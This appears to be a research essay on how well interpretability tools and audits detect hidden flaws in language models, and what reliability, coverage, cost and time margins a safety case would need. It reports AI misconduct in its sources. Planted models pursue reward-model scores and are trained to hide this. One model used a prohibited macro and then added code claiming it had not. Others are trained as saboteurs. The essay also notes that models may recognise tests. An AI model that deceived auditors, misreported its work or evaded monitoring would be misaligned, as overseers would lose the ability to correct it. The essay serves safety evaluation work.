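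Checking soon becomes the bottleneck. Even if agents succeeded every time, people would still spend 20 minutes checking each three-hour task, which limits the speed-up to a factor of nine. At 0.75 doublings a year, A would reach that limit in early 2030. Agents save time only when checking takes less than p times as long as the task. If checking took an hour and a half instead of 20 minutes, using October's agents would take slightly longer than doing the work by hand.

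### Taking an AI analyst's word

How long a check takes depends on what the AI analyst reports. If it reports that the model answers "Houston" whenever the prompt contains a date, anyone can confirm this in seconds by typing a few prompts. But if it reports that it found no flaws, there is no specific test to run, and an assurance level depends mostly on reports of this kind.

People can estimate the average quality of an AI's labels by checking a small random sample. If about 5% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 1,800 is enough to estimate the error rate to within a percentage point. At 30 seconds per label, that takes 15 hours whether the dictionary has a million latents or a billion, so this part of the human work doesn't grow with the subject model.

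The same sample is almost useless for finding one particular mistake. If a dictionary of 16 million latents contains one for the Houston trigger, the chance that the sample of 1,800 includes it is about one in 9,000. An analyst that labels 99.99% of latents correctly still gets 1,600 of them wrong, and the latent for the trigger could be one of those.

An AI analyst could also mislabel a latent on purpose, and the risk is greatest when the analyst is related to the subject model. Both networks in a natural language autoencoder start as copies of the subject, so they begin with any flaw hidden in its parameters. Using analysts from several developers would reduce this risk, as would requiring every claim to include an experiment that others can repeat, such as swapping "Texas" features for "California" ones in the Dallas example.

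Controls help catch careless analysts. Paulo and colleagues ran their intervention test on an untrained autoencoder and on real latents with randomly assigned explanations, and found that genuine explanations of real latents scored higher. A team could similarly mix latents from an untrained network into those given to an AI analyst and count how many it explains confidently. An analyst that recognised the controls could still pass them and hide something elsewhere. To judge a report of "no flaws found", people need to know how often that analyst misses real flaws, and the direct way to measure this is to give it models with deliberately planted flaws.

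## Whether present tools find the flaws they are meant to find

Estimates of α and of automation describe how much work an analysis takes. They help a forecaster only if that work makes analysts more likely to find a flaw, and most published measures of progress don't test whether it does.

### Scores that a bad explanation can pass

A sparse autoencoder can have low reconstruction error and labels that score well but still be of little use to an auditor. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an extreme case in which almost every latent represents a specific pair of words and the few remaining latents do all the reconstruction. The labels would score very well on average, although nobody could interpret the latents that do the reconstruction. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on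 practical tasks.

The English descriptions that natural language autoencoders produce have a related problem. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody can check them directly, so training rewards only accurate rebuilding of the activation. Suppose the description for the Dallas prompt mentions Texas and, wrongly, the state's governor. If the network that does the rebuilding ignores the governor, training doesn't penalize the false claim. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) traces this gap to the training objective. Anthropic's versions recover 60% to 80% of the variation in activations, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this figure measures how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals, not whether the descriptions are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions made false claims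 about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proved that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader could tell a true description from a false one. For example, the two networks could swap the words "Texas" and "Ohio" throughout, and the rebuilt activations would be just as accurate. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) measured usefulness with auditing tasks, such as working out whether a hint had misled a model. Results on every task improved early in training, but some got worse with extended training.

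### Four teams and a hidden objective

A planted-flaw test measures detection directly because whoever planted the flaw knows the right answer. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue high scores from its reward model, the program that grades its answers during training, even when this made the answers worse. The training text included invented documents about what reward models prefer. They then trained the model not to reveal its objective.

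*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that four teams that knew none of this investigated the model, and three found the objective. Those three had the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the replies. The result doesn't isolate the contribution of interpretability, because a team that can search the training data may not need to look inside the model.

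People can attempt such a test only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes giving the same model to AI agents. A single agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. A system that ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings found it in 42%. Anthropic found both interpretability and data search key to success. It had developed the agents on this test, so the success rates may not apply to other models.

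In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to separating the two contributions. They gave auditing agents natural language autoencoders, and those agents found the cause of the same model's misbehaviour more often than agents with other tools. They could find it even without the training data. This is good evidence that interpretability helped, at least for this one model.

### Fifty-six models with planted flaws

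AuditBench uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B instead of a single model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behaviour in some models with chat transcripts that demonstrate it and in others with documents that describe it. They also trained the models not to confess by showing them evasive answers, and for some models they penalised confessions too.

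An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each tool. It could always chat with the model, and at the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used only the target model's outputs. In each, an auxiliary model wrote many varied prompts for the target. The success rate rose to 58.0% when these prompts made the target complete raw text, 53.2% when they made it write the user's next message, and 51.6% when they made it continue an answer whose first words were already fixed.

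The internal tools were sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to activations from an earlier layer. On average they helped only with the easiest models:

| Source of the flaw | Training against confession | Average effect of adding an internal tool |
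|---|---|---|
| Documents | Evasive answers | Success rises from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | Evasive answers | Almost none (about 34% either way) |
| Documents | Evasive answers and penalties | Success falls by 3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Evasive answers and penalties | Success falls by 3.8 points |

Tools can lower the success rate by distracting the agent. For example, steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent then spent its time on them. The overall success rate with that tool was 22.3%.

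Some individual results were much better. One flaw was scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when users discussed specific legislation. In the easiest version, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. However, it found the flaw in 15 runs with each of two output-only tools.

In the flaw most like the Houston trigger, a model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No internal tool helped the agent find it. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the agent found the flaw in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. These results are what one would expect if the features behind a trigger are inactive until something sets them off.

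These rates are far below the example standard of finding 95 of every 100 flaws, even though the agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. The benchmark also has no clean models, so it can't measure the rate of false alarms. However, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model would probably do better today.

More runs would only partly solve the problem. With chat alone, the agent found one flaw, an excessive concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs, but it rarely found the favouritism towards Anthropic. Each run also produces up to ten guesses that somebody has to check. On models trained with transcripts and penalties, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. Under the margin formula, enough work always reaches the assurance level, but present tools may not reach it for flaws like these, however much work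 is done.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

A tool's success also depends on how researchers planted the flaw. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues trained 61 models of about a billion parameters to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian dishes whenever food comes up. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Internal tools still varied widely in their success across training methods. Success was often lowest when the researchers worked the quirk into the model's original training data, which is probably closest to how a natural flaw arises. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

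Planting flaws in a model can also make tools look worse than they are. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that training a flaw into a model often damages its general abilities, and that the logit lens tended to reveal more about the less damaged models. The detection rate for planted flaws could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for natural ones.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by studying behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI agent looked for oddities in models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

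A second agent then had to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. It could read the original conversation and, in some trials, use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. None of these tools made its predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with agents from three developers, and again after another AI model had worked overnight to optimise how the agents used the tools.

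Their explanation is that a planted flaw often appears in the activations as a concept absent from the prompt, so an analyst can look for whatever is out of place. But the cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as a parameter's name, and the tools report it alongside everything else the model represents. When an edit did change the behaviour, the English descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

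One limit of the test is that it excluded any tool that changes activations, because an agent with such a tool could come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. Another is that an investigator could find the causes of all the behaviours by editing prompts, for about $1 to $2 per behaviour, and interpretability is most needed where prompt editing can't find the cause. Karvonen and colleagues still consider failure on this test a bad sign for harder cases, which seems right.

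### Probes against dictionaries

When analysts already know what to look for, the simplest tool for reading a model's internals often works best. Smith and colleagues trained detectors of harmful intent on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They tested them on 3,850 prompts from different datasets, some with unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's refusals). A linear probe on the raw activations scored 0.999 on the new prompts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

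A detector based on a single latent could not fit the training prompts. A detector based on about 20 latents did fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team had expected the latents to do better than the probe, because a few meaningful latents should be less prone to learn accidental patterns in the training data. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025.

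Other comparisons mostly agree. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that adding autoencoder-based detectors to standard ones brought no consistent improvement. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, found that simple methods also beat sparse autoencoders at steering. Smith and colleagues cite one study, on detecting misuse of biology, that slightly favoured the autoencoders.

The closest thing to a later reversal comes from Goodfire, a company that works with these tools. Its *Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection*, about finding personal information in text, suggests that earlier tests may have undervalued sparse autoencoders by using clean labels and familiar data. That criticism is fair for some of the tests, but Smith and colleagues deliberately tested on unfamiliar data.

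A probe still requires someone to suspect the flaw. The autoencoder revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, which nobody had thought to check. A probe trained on the uncorrected data might have learned to detect question marks. Autoencoders do worse than probes on known targets, but their ability to reveal the unexpected is the main reason to keep using them for unknown flaws like the Houston trigger.

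### Audits before release

Behavioural tests can be enough when a model doesn't hide its flaw. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor who reviewed the results identified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues claim only that such an audit would catch open sabotage, and they leave subtle or concealed sabotage to later work. Three saboteurs are also too few to establish a detection rate.

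Interpretability tools have helped with audits of real models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions of its activations suggested it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led Anthropic to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. In another case, the model ignored a calculator that the auditors had rigged to return 492, and gave the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand, and circuit tracing supported this.

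In a more worrying case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro during training that its instructions prohibited, then added a line of code stating that it had used none. The descriptions suggested that it was reasoning about how to mislead a grader, but its written output contained no such reasoning.

It is harder to judge how much these audits needed interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published case studies, including the Russian replies and the calculator, and found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in each from a description of the behaviour alone. They did not examine the Mythos Preview case.

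Auditors also use the tools to check whether a model suspects it is being tested, since good behaviour is then weaker evidence of how it will act in normal use. In one test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined without mentioning any suspicion in its written reasoning, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

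Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measure indirectly. It detected suspicion more often in tests than in real use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. Karvonen and colleagues report that Anthropic applied interpretability to similar questions without known answers in the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, which describe the models' capabilities and safety. Most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools. A description that mentions suspicion is some evidence that the model was suspicious, but suspicion may be present even when a description omits it.

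### Nanda's argument

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the founders of the field, once thought that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He now expects that, without a major breakthrough, neither interpretability nor behavioural tests will provide such safeguards for superintelligent systems. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarises his position as a warning that the most ambitious vision for the field is probably dead.

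Nanda agrees that tests of behaviour have deep flaws, but thinks interpretability needs the same scrutiny. He is responding to the appealing argument that people should look inside models because a deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear, while faking its internal computation seems much harder. Present tools miss some features and misdescribe others, and researchers have no ground truth to check the results against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special-case rules alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the clean part but isn't sure.

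The hardest step is proving a negative, because analysts who find no mechanism for deception may have missed it. Nanda asks whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough. He is not very confident in this view, partly because he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

He still wants the research to continue, because interpretability can be one of several imperfect layers of defence. Probes can screen everything a model does using little compute and flag suspicious cases for slower checks. Other tools can make behavioural tests more informative, for example by changing whether a model treats a situation as a test. They can also point to possible causes of odd behaviour, which people then verify by other means.

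Adding an internal tool to tests of behaviour helps only if it finds flaws that the tests miss. Suppose the tests miss 20% of flaws and the tool misses 60%. Using both misses 12% if their failures are independent, but still 20% if the tool finds only flaws that the tests also find. AuditBench gives some reason to expect overlap, since output-only tools also found the flaw that sparse autoencoders helped reveal.

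One answer to the problem of proving a negative is that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. This would work in principle, but present tools are far from explaining that much of a model. Even OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary missed a substantial part of a single layer of GPT-4.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends a more ambitious programme. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. He also lists cases in which studying a network's internals led to better models. But he concedes that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer. He gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely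 flattering in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed it without analysing the model's internals.

If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on a massive amount of adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests start to fail. In practice this is close to Nanda's position, and the two disagree mainly about what deeper theory might eventually achieve. Finding the faulty data behind Opus 4.6's Russian replies is close to the success story Potts said he lacked, although the fault was minor.

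### Detection rates across model sizes

Forecasting requires knowing how detection changes as models grow, and nobody appears to have measured this for interpretability tools. The closest test used only models' outputs. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors tried five techniques on models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters that had a secret loyalty to a particular principal. Before the auditors knew who the principal was, they detected the loyalty in none of the models, and a rate of zero at every size gives no information about α. Once they knew, detection rose modestly, and no model size was clearly easier to audit than another.

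Other studies cover several models but don't allow a comparison by size. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained natural language autoencoders for three Claude models, with a different training budget for each, and warn against treating the results as a controlled comparison across scale. Sheshadri and colleagues drew all their main results from 70-billion-parameter Llama models. They also released versions of their flawed models based on Qwen 3 14B, but these differ from the Llama models in family as well as size.

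The forecast therefore lacks its most important curve, which would show how much work it takes to reach a fixed level of assurance as models grow. The range of 1 to 3 for α is a substitute based largely on reconstruction quality.

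## What margins a safety case would need

Developers release models without knowing how detection changes with model size. They release each model because they judge it safe enough, and a safety case gives the reasons for that judgement so that other people can check them. If some of those reasons come from interpretability, the case also has to show how far the tools exceed the minimum performance it requires, because an update or a mistaken assumption may eliminate that margin.

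### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case presents evidence about a system and a structured argument for why that evidence shows the system to be safe for a given use in a given environment. This definition follows the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which UK AISI cites in its work on AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965.

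Suppose a developer claims that its model has no hidden trigger like the one that produces "Houston". The evidence is that analysts found all 59 triggers another team had planted in other models, and found none in this one. An argument must connect this evidence to the claim by showing that the 59 triggers resemble whatever might be in this model, and that nobody has retrained the model since the audit. Critics would mostly attack the argument, since nobody disputes the count. Feakins and colleagues found a published AI safety case that omitted the argument and supported a claim of "no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence.

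A safety case could rest mainly on interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the kind of claim this would allow, namely that no mechanism in the model would make it deliberately misbehave. Proving this mathematically for a large general model would take far more understanding than current methods provide.

Interpretability could also be one of several independent supports for a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for safety into four categories: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would stop it, it is trustworthy despite being able to cause one, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. Interpretability mainly supports the argument that the model is trustworthy. If the developer can also show that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, the case still holds even if the interpretability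 evidence is wrong.

The least demanding role for interpretability tools is to check other evidence, for example by looking for signs that a model suspected it was being tested. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) requires high confidence from an alignment evaluation that forms a significant part of a safety case, but considers even low-confidence techniques useful for checking whether a model's written reasoning matches its computation. The margin a safety case needs therefore depends on how much of the case would fail if the tools were wrong.

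### Anthropic's 2024 sketch

*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), by Roger Grosse of Anthropic, outlines three possible safety cases, one of them based on interpretability. ASL-4, or AI Safety Level 4, was a tier in the company's policy at the time for models that might be able to cause a catastrophe. The sketches are not official policy, and Grosse wrote that none of them "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

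In the interpretability sketch, researchers use sparse autoencoders or similar tools to find "features of high concern", such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan. Software then monitors these features while the model is in use. If they activate more than a handful of times, the company discontinues the model and goes back to a weaker one. Researchers also manipulate features to test whether the model behaves differently when it believes nobody is testing it. To validate the method, one team trains misaligned models to evade detection and another tries to catch them.

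The sketch makes at least five assumptions:

- **Researchers can find the features.** A feature of high concern almost never activates in ordinary use, so ordinary text contains few examples of it. When Goldowsky-Dill, in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, asked how anyone would find one, the reply on behalf of the sketch called this an open problem.
- **The features carry over to real use.** Researchers might learn them from an earlier version of the model or from transcripts of harmful behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill thinks they could gather enough evidence to call the transfer likely, but not enough to be highly confident.
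- **Sabotage requires these features.** Researchers can switch a feature off in a planted-flaw model and see whether the sabotage stops.
- **The model can't disguise its activations.** The sketch considers this implausible if training never gives the model feedback about the monitored features, but it leaves the justification to a future case.
- **The planted-flaw models are realistic.** If natural misalignment works differently, catching the planted kind proves little.

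The assumption that sabotage requires the monitored features is the hardest to support. Switching a feature off can show that one model needed it, but not that every model would. Researchers could already test the assumption about disguise. A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of the sketch suggested asking a model to write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping its "Golden Gate Bridge" feature as inactive as possible, then checking whether larger models do this better.

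The shutdown rule also requires a very low rate of false alarms. Suppose a model handles a billion conversations and a "handful" means five. A detector that wrongly flags one in a million conversations would raise a thousand false alarms and shut down a harmless model. To avoid this, it could wrongly flag at most one in 200 million. Developers can estimate this rate from ordinary use, but they have no comparable way to measure how often the detector misses sabotage.

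### Why Anthropic wrote a "risk report"

Anthropic's first full assessment of this kind, for Claude Opus 4, did not follow the sketch. Bowman (2025) explained in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the company chose the weaker name "risk report" because "safety case" often implies rigorous methods based on decades of failure statistics, which AI safety doesn't have.

The team had planned to base its case on three largely independent claims: the model can't commit catastrophic sabotage, it doesn't want to, and the company would catch it if it tried. None of these claims was fully supported. Without monitoring, current models can already do "a lot of quite scary things". Bowman was fairly convinced that they have no lasting malign intentions, but he could not rule out rare failures in which something in a conversation makes a model act out of character. No leading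 developer had all the monitoring infrastructure that a strong control argument needs.

The final report, about 60 pages long, instead describes nine pathways to catastrophe, such as the model stealing its own parameters. It defends a few dozen small claims and uses them to argue that the risk from each pathway is low. The work took about six months and required talking to hundreds of people, so the report came out months after the model. The team also learned where better evidence would help most. An interpretability method they had not prioritised could have made one part of the case much stronger, and a file-permissions problem nobody had been tracking mattered to two or three pathways.

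Feakins and colleagues, who come from the safety assurance field, argue that AI safety cases borrow the name of an established practice but leave out much of its substance. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. They identify hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest and record who accepts the remaining risk. The AI versions mostly try to justify a release after development has finished. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests.

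They also accept qualitative arguments as a normal part of safety assurance and expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for AI, so in their view a lack of failure statistics would not by itself disqualify a safety case. Their criticism is fair, and it matters for interpretability because developers make some of the most useful decisions before the audit. A developer who trains a model against its probes can't later restore the probes' value as evidence. Their worked example shows how to organise a case about deceptive models, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence that anyone can detect them.

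In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic bases its assessment of misalignment on eight main claims, with likelihoods given in words. For example, it calls unknown severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour "very unlikely". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing.

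### What developers' frameworks require

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from 2023, suggested that ASL-4 might require developers to use interpretability to show mechanistically that a model is unlikely to engage in certain catastrophic behaviours. The less demanding current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), includes plans for alignment assessments that "meaningfully" incorporate mechanistic interpretability once models can automate AI research. Its industry-wide recommendations call for evidence that models lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage, but don't specify interpretability as the method.

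Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes a more specific goal, part of which was for interpretability to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". The company had high confidence in meeting the other parts but only moderate confidence in this one, partly because analysing a new frontier model might take longer than the time before its release. It retired the goal on October 19, 2026. By then all recent system cards included interpretability evidence, but it had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than intended.

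None of these documents sets a numerical standard for interpretability. A framework text from METR (2025), partly derived from the European Union's Code of Practice for AI, requires model evaluations to include "appropriate safety margins", but that phrase doesn't specify a number.

Anthropic's policy once contained a numerical margin, though not for interpretability. It called for evaluations with a sixfold "scaling buffer", so that Anthropic would have warning before a larger model became dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed some of its evaluations to establish this buffer, because it could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques. Even if it could have, a sixfold buffer in compute would last only about 13 months, because training compute grows fivefold a year.

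### Four margins

A safety case that relies on interpretability needs at least four margins. The names and formulas here are illustrative, because the field has no standard ones.

| Margin | Formula | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | log₂(permitted miss rate / highest miss rate consistent with the tests) | bits |
| Coverage | log₂(permitted unexplained share / actual unexplained share) | bits |
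| Cost | log₂(capacity / work needed to reach the assurance level) | bits |
| Time | time until models outgrow the tools − (deployment life + time to build better tools) | years |

A safety case meets its standard only if every margin is zero or higher, so a surplus on one margin can't make up for a deficit on another. For example, a team with plenty of spare capacity may still lack a tool that finds the flaw.

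### Reliability and the 299 trials

Suppose analysts miss a fraction m of flaws. If the trials are independent, the probability that they find every flaw in n trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that m is below some limit, analysts need enough trials that a miss rate at the limit would produce a perfect record at most 5% of the time:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m)

Supporting a miss rate below 5% or 1% requires the 59 or 299 trials mentioned earlier, with no misses, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. In general, n trials without a miss support a miss rate below about 3/n. With one miss, the 1% limit requires 473 trials in total.

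If the safety case permits a miss rate of 5%, a perfect record in 299 trials gives a reliability margin of 2.3 bits. Anthropic's audit found all three saboteurs, but at the same confidence this shows only that the miss rate is below 63%. Its margin against the 5% limit is therefore −3.7 bits.

The trials also have to be independent. A team might plant 13 behaviours and train 23 models with each, for a total of 299 models. If analysts either always find a given behaviour or always miss it, the test has just 13 independent trials, and a perfect record shows only that the miss rate is below 21%.

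Even 299 unrelated planted flaws can mislead, because the calculation applies only to the population of flaws they were drawn from. Detection rates vary widely with the method of planting, and a natural flaw may not look unusual in the activations. Suppose analysts miss 1% of natural flaws that resemble the planted ones and half of those that don't. If one natural flaw in ten doesn't resemble them, analysts miss about 6% overall. More trials with the same kinds of planted flaw would not reveal this higher miss rate.

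### The unexplained share

A safety case claiming that nothing dangerous remains in the model depends on coverage, which varies greatly with how analysts measure what they have explained. For example, OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 leaves 1.8% unexplained on the more common measure, but 90% when measured by lost training compute. If the case allows 5% to be unexplained, the coverage margin is +1.5 bits on the first measure and −4.2 bits on the second. A coverage percentage is therefore close to meaningless unless the safety case names the measure.

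A small unexplained share of a model can also be large in absolute terms. In a model with 100 billion parameters, 0.1% is 100 million parameters, nearly as many as in GPT-2 small, and a single trigger for harmful behavior needs far fewer. If a model grows tenfold and the unexplained share stays the same, the unexplained part also grows tenfold. A percentage supports a safety claim only if the developer can discard the unexplained part or show that it can't do harm.

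### Spare capacity and spare time

The interpretability margin M is the base-2 logarithm of the number of full analyses a team can do in a year divided by the number it needs. A team that can do eight a year for a model of the current size has a margin of 3 bits if it needs only one, but 1 bit if it has four releases a year and each needs a full analysis.

A team with capacity to spare over a whole year can still miss a release deadline. At eight analyses a year, each takes about six and a half weeks. If the company releases a model four weeks after training ends, the margin for that release is log₂(4/6.5), or −0.7 bits. Anthropic's warning about release dates describes this problem.

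The time margin adapts Mosca's inequality about replacing encryption before someone breaks it. A developer keeps releasing models while researchers build better tools, and the last model released before those tools arrive stays in use for its full deployment life. If deployment lasts one year, better tools take two, and models outgrow present tools in three, then the time margin is zero and any delay makes it negative.

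The formula counts deployment life because developers keep updating models in use, and each update may need a fresh analysis with tools that no longer suffice. A developer that guarantees not to change a model can leave this term out and gain a year in the example. For open-weight models, deployment life has no known end, because nobody can withdraw every copy and anyone can train a copy further.

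The date when models outgrow the tools is the hardest input to estimate. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Such a change could use up several years of time margin at once.

### Two safeguards with a shared weakness

No single tool is reliable enough, so a developer will usually combine several. For example, an interpretability audit might miss 100 of 1,000 flaws, and a monitor that runs while the model is in use might miss 50 of the same 1,000. If their failures are independent, the monitor will miss 5% of the 100 flaws the audit missed, so 5 will get past both.

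Now suppose that 20 of the flaws defeat both safeguards for a shared reason, such as the model's ability to detect when someone is watching. Among the other 980, the audit misses 80 and the monitor misses 30. If those failures are independent, about 2 flaws escape both (80 × 30 / 980), for a total of 22. Each safeguard still misses the same number of flaws as before, but more than four times as many get past both.

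This also changes which improvements are worth making. Halving the audit's misses from 100 to 50, with the same 20 shared failures, reduces the total only from 22 to 21. Halving the shared failures to 10 reduces it to 14, even if each safeguard still misses as many flaws as before. A developer could try to reduce shared failures by using monitors from another company, or by building one safeguard on activations and the other on restrictions that don't depend on understanding the model.

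A developer has to test two safeguards together to find out how often they fail together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that developers evaluate safeguards both individually and as integrated systems. If two safeguards each catch all of the same 299 flaws, the developer can claim only that their joint miss rate is below 1%. The results don't justify multiplying the two individual 1% limits to claim a joint rate below 0.01%, which would take about 30,000 trials to test directly.

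The August risk report has the same problem, though its estimates are in words. It calls unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" based on four claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". The conclusion can reasonably be stronger than any single claim if the claims are at least partly independent. But the report lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. That would weaken both the company's current alignment assessment and the evidence from its good experience with earlier models.

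### Safety factors and known loads

Engineers routinely work with margins that look small when expressed in bits. Aircraft structures must withstand 1.5 times the highest load designers expect in service, a margin of about 0.6 bits. This margin is enough because engineers have measured the loads on many aircraft over many years and can bend a test wing until it breaks. The factor of 1.5 covers the remaining variation in materials, manufacturing and use.

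Interpretability has no equivalent of the known load that engineers use to set a safety margin. The closest would be the difficulty of detecting the hardest flaw a model will contain, but nobody has a record of naturally occurring flaws from which to estimate it. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which a wing can't do. Copying a safety factor of 1.5, or even 10, from engineering would therefore not be useful without the knowledge that engineers base it on.

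A better idea to borrow is the safety integrity level, which Feakins and colleagues suggest could have an equivalent in AI. Engineers first assess the risk, then set how reliable a protective system must be. Under the international standard IEC 61508, a system that acts only when needed may fail up to once in ten demands at level 1. Each higher level makes the limit ten times stricter, reaching once in 10,000 at level 4. If interpreters applied the same scale to missed flaws, 299 perfect trials would just reach level 2, and level 4 would take about 30,000. Feakins and colleagues note that safety engineers have long had reservations about these levels.

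### A claim with an expiry date

Cryptographic standards attach dates to key sizes, but a statement that analysts "found no evidence of deception" has no end date, so people may keep relying on it after the conditions that made it true have changed. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring a risk report every three to six months, each with a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication, and extra analyses for models that change the assessment. The August report shows why these requirements are needed. It covers models as of July 15, 2026, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out was before Anthropic released Opus 5.

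An expiring interpretability claim for the Houston example, with invented results, might state:

- **Subject:** one exact version of the model, identified by a digital fingerprint of its parameters, as of December 5, 2026.
- **Flaw:** any trigger in a prompt that changes the model's answer to a factual question.
- **Reliability:** analysts found all 59 planted triggers, no two of them variants of the same behaviour, and raised no false alarm on 299 clean models.
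- **Coverage:** the unexplained share at each layer, with the measure named.
- **Cost and time:** a full repeat analysis takes three weeks, and better tools are two years away.
- **Independence:** nobody used the audit tools in training, and the monitor comes from another developer.
- **Exclusions:** flaws that someone has trained the model to conceal from these tools.
- **Expiry:** June 5, 2027, or sooner if anyone trains the model further or demonstrates a trigger that the tools miss.

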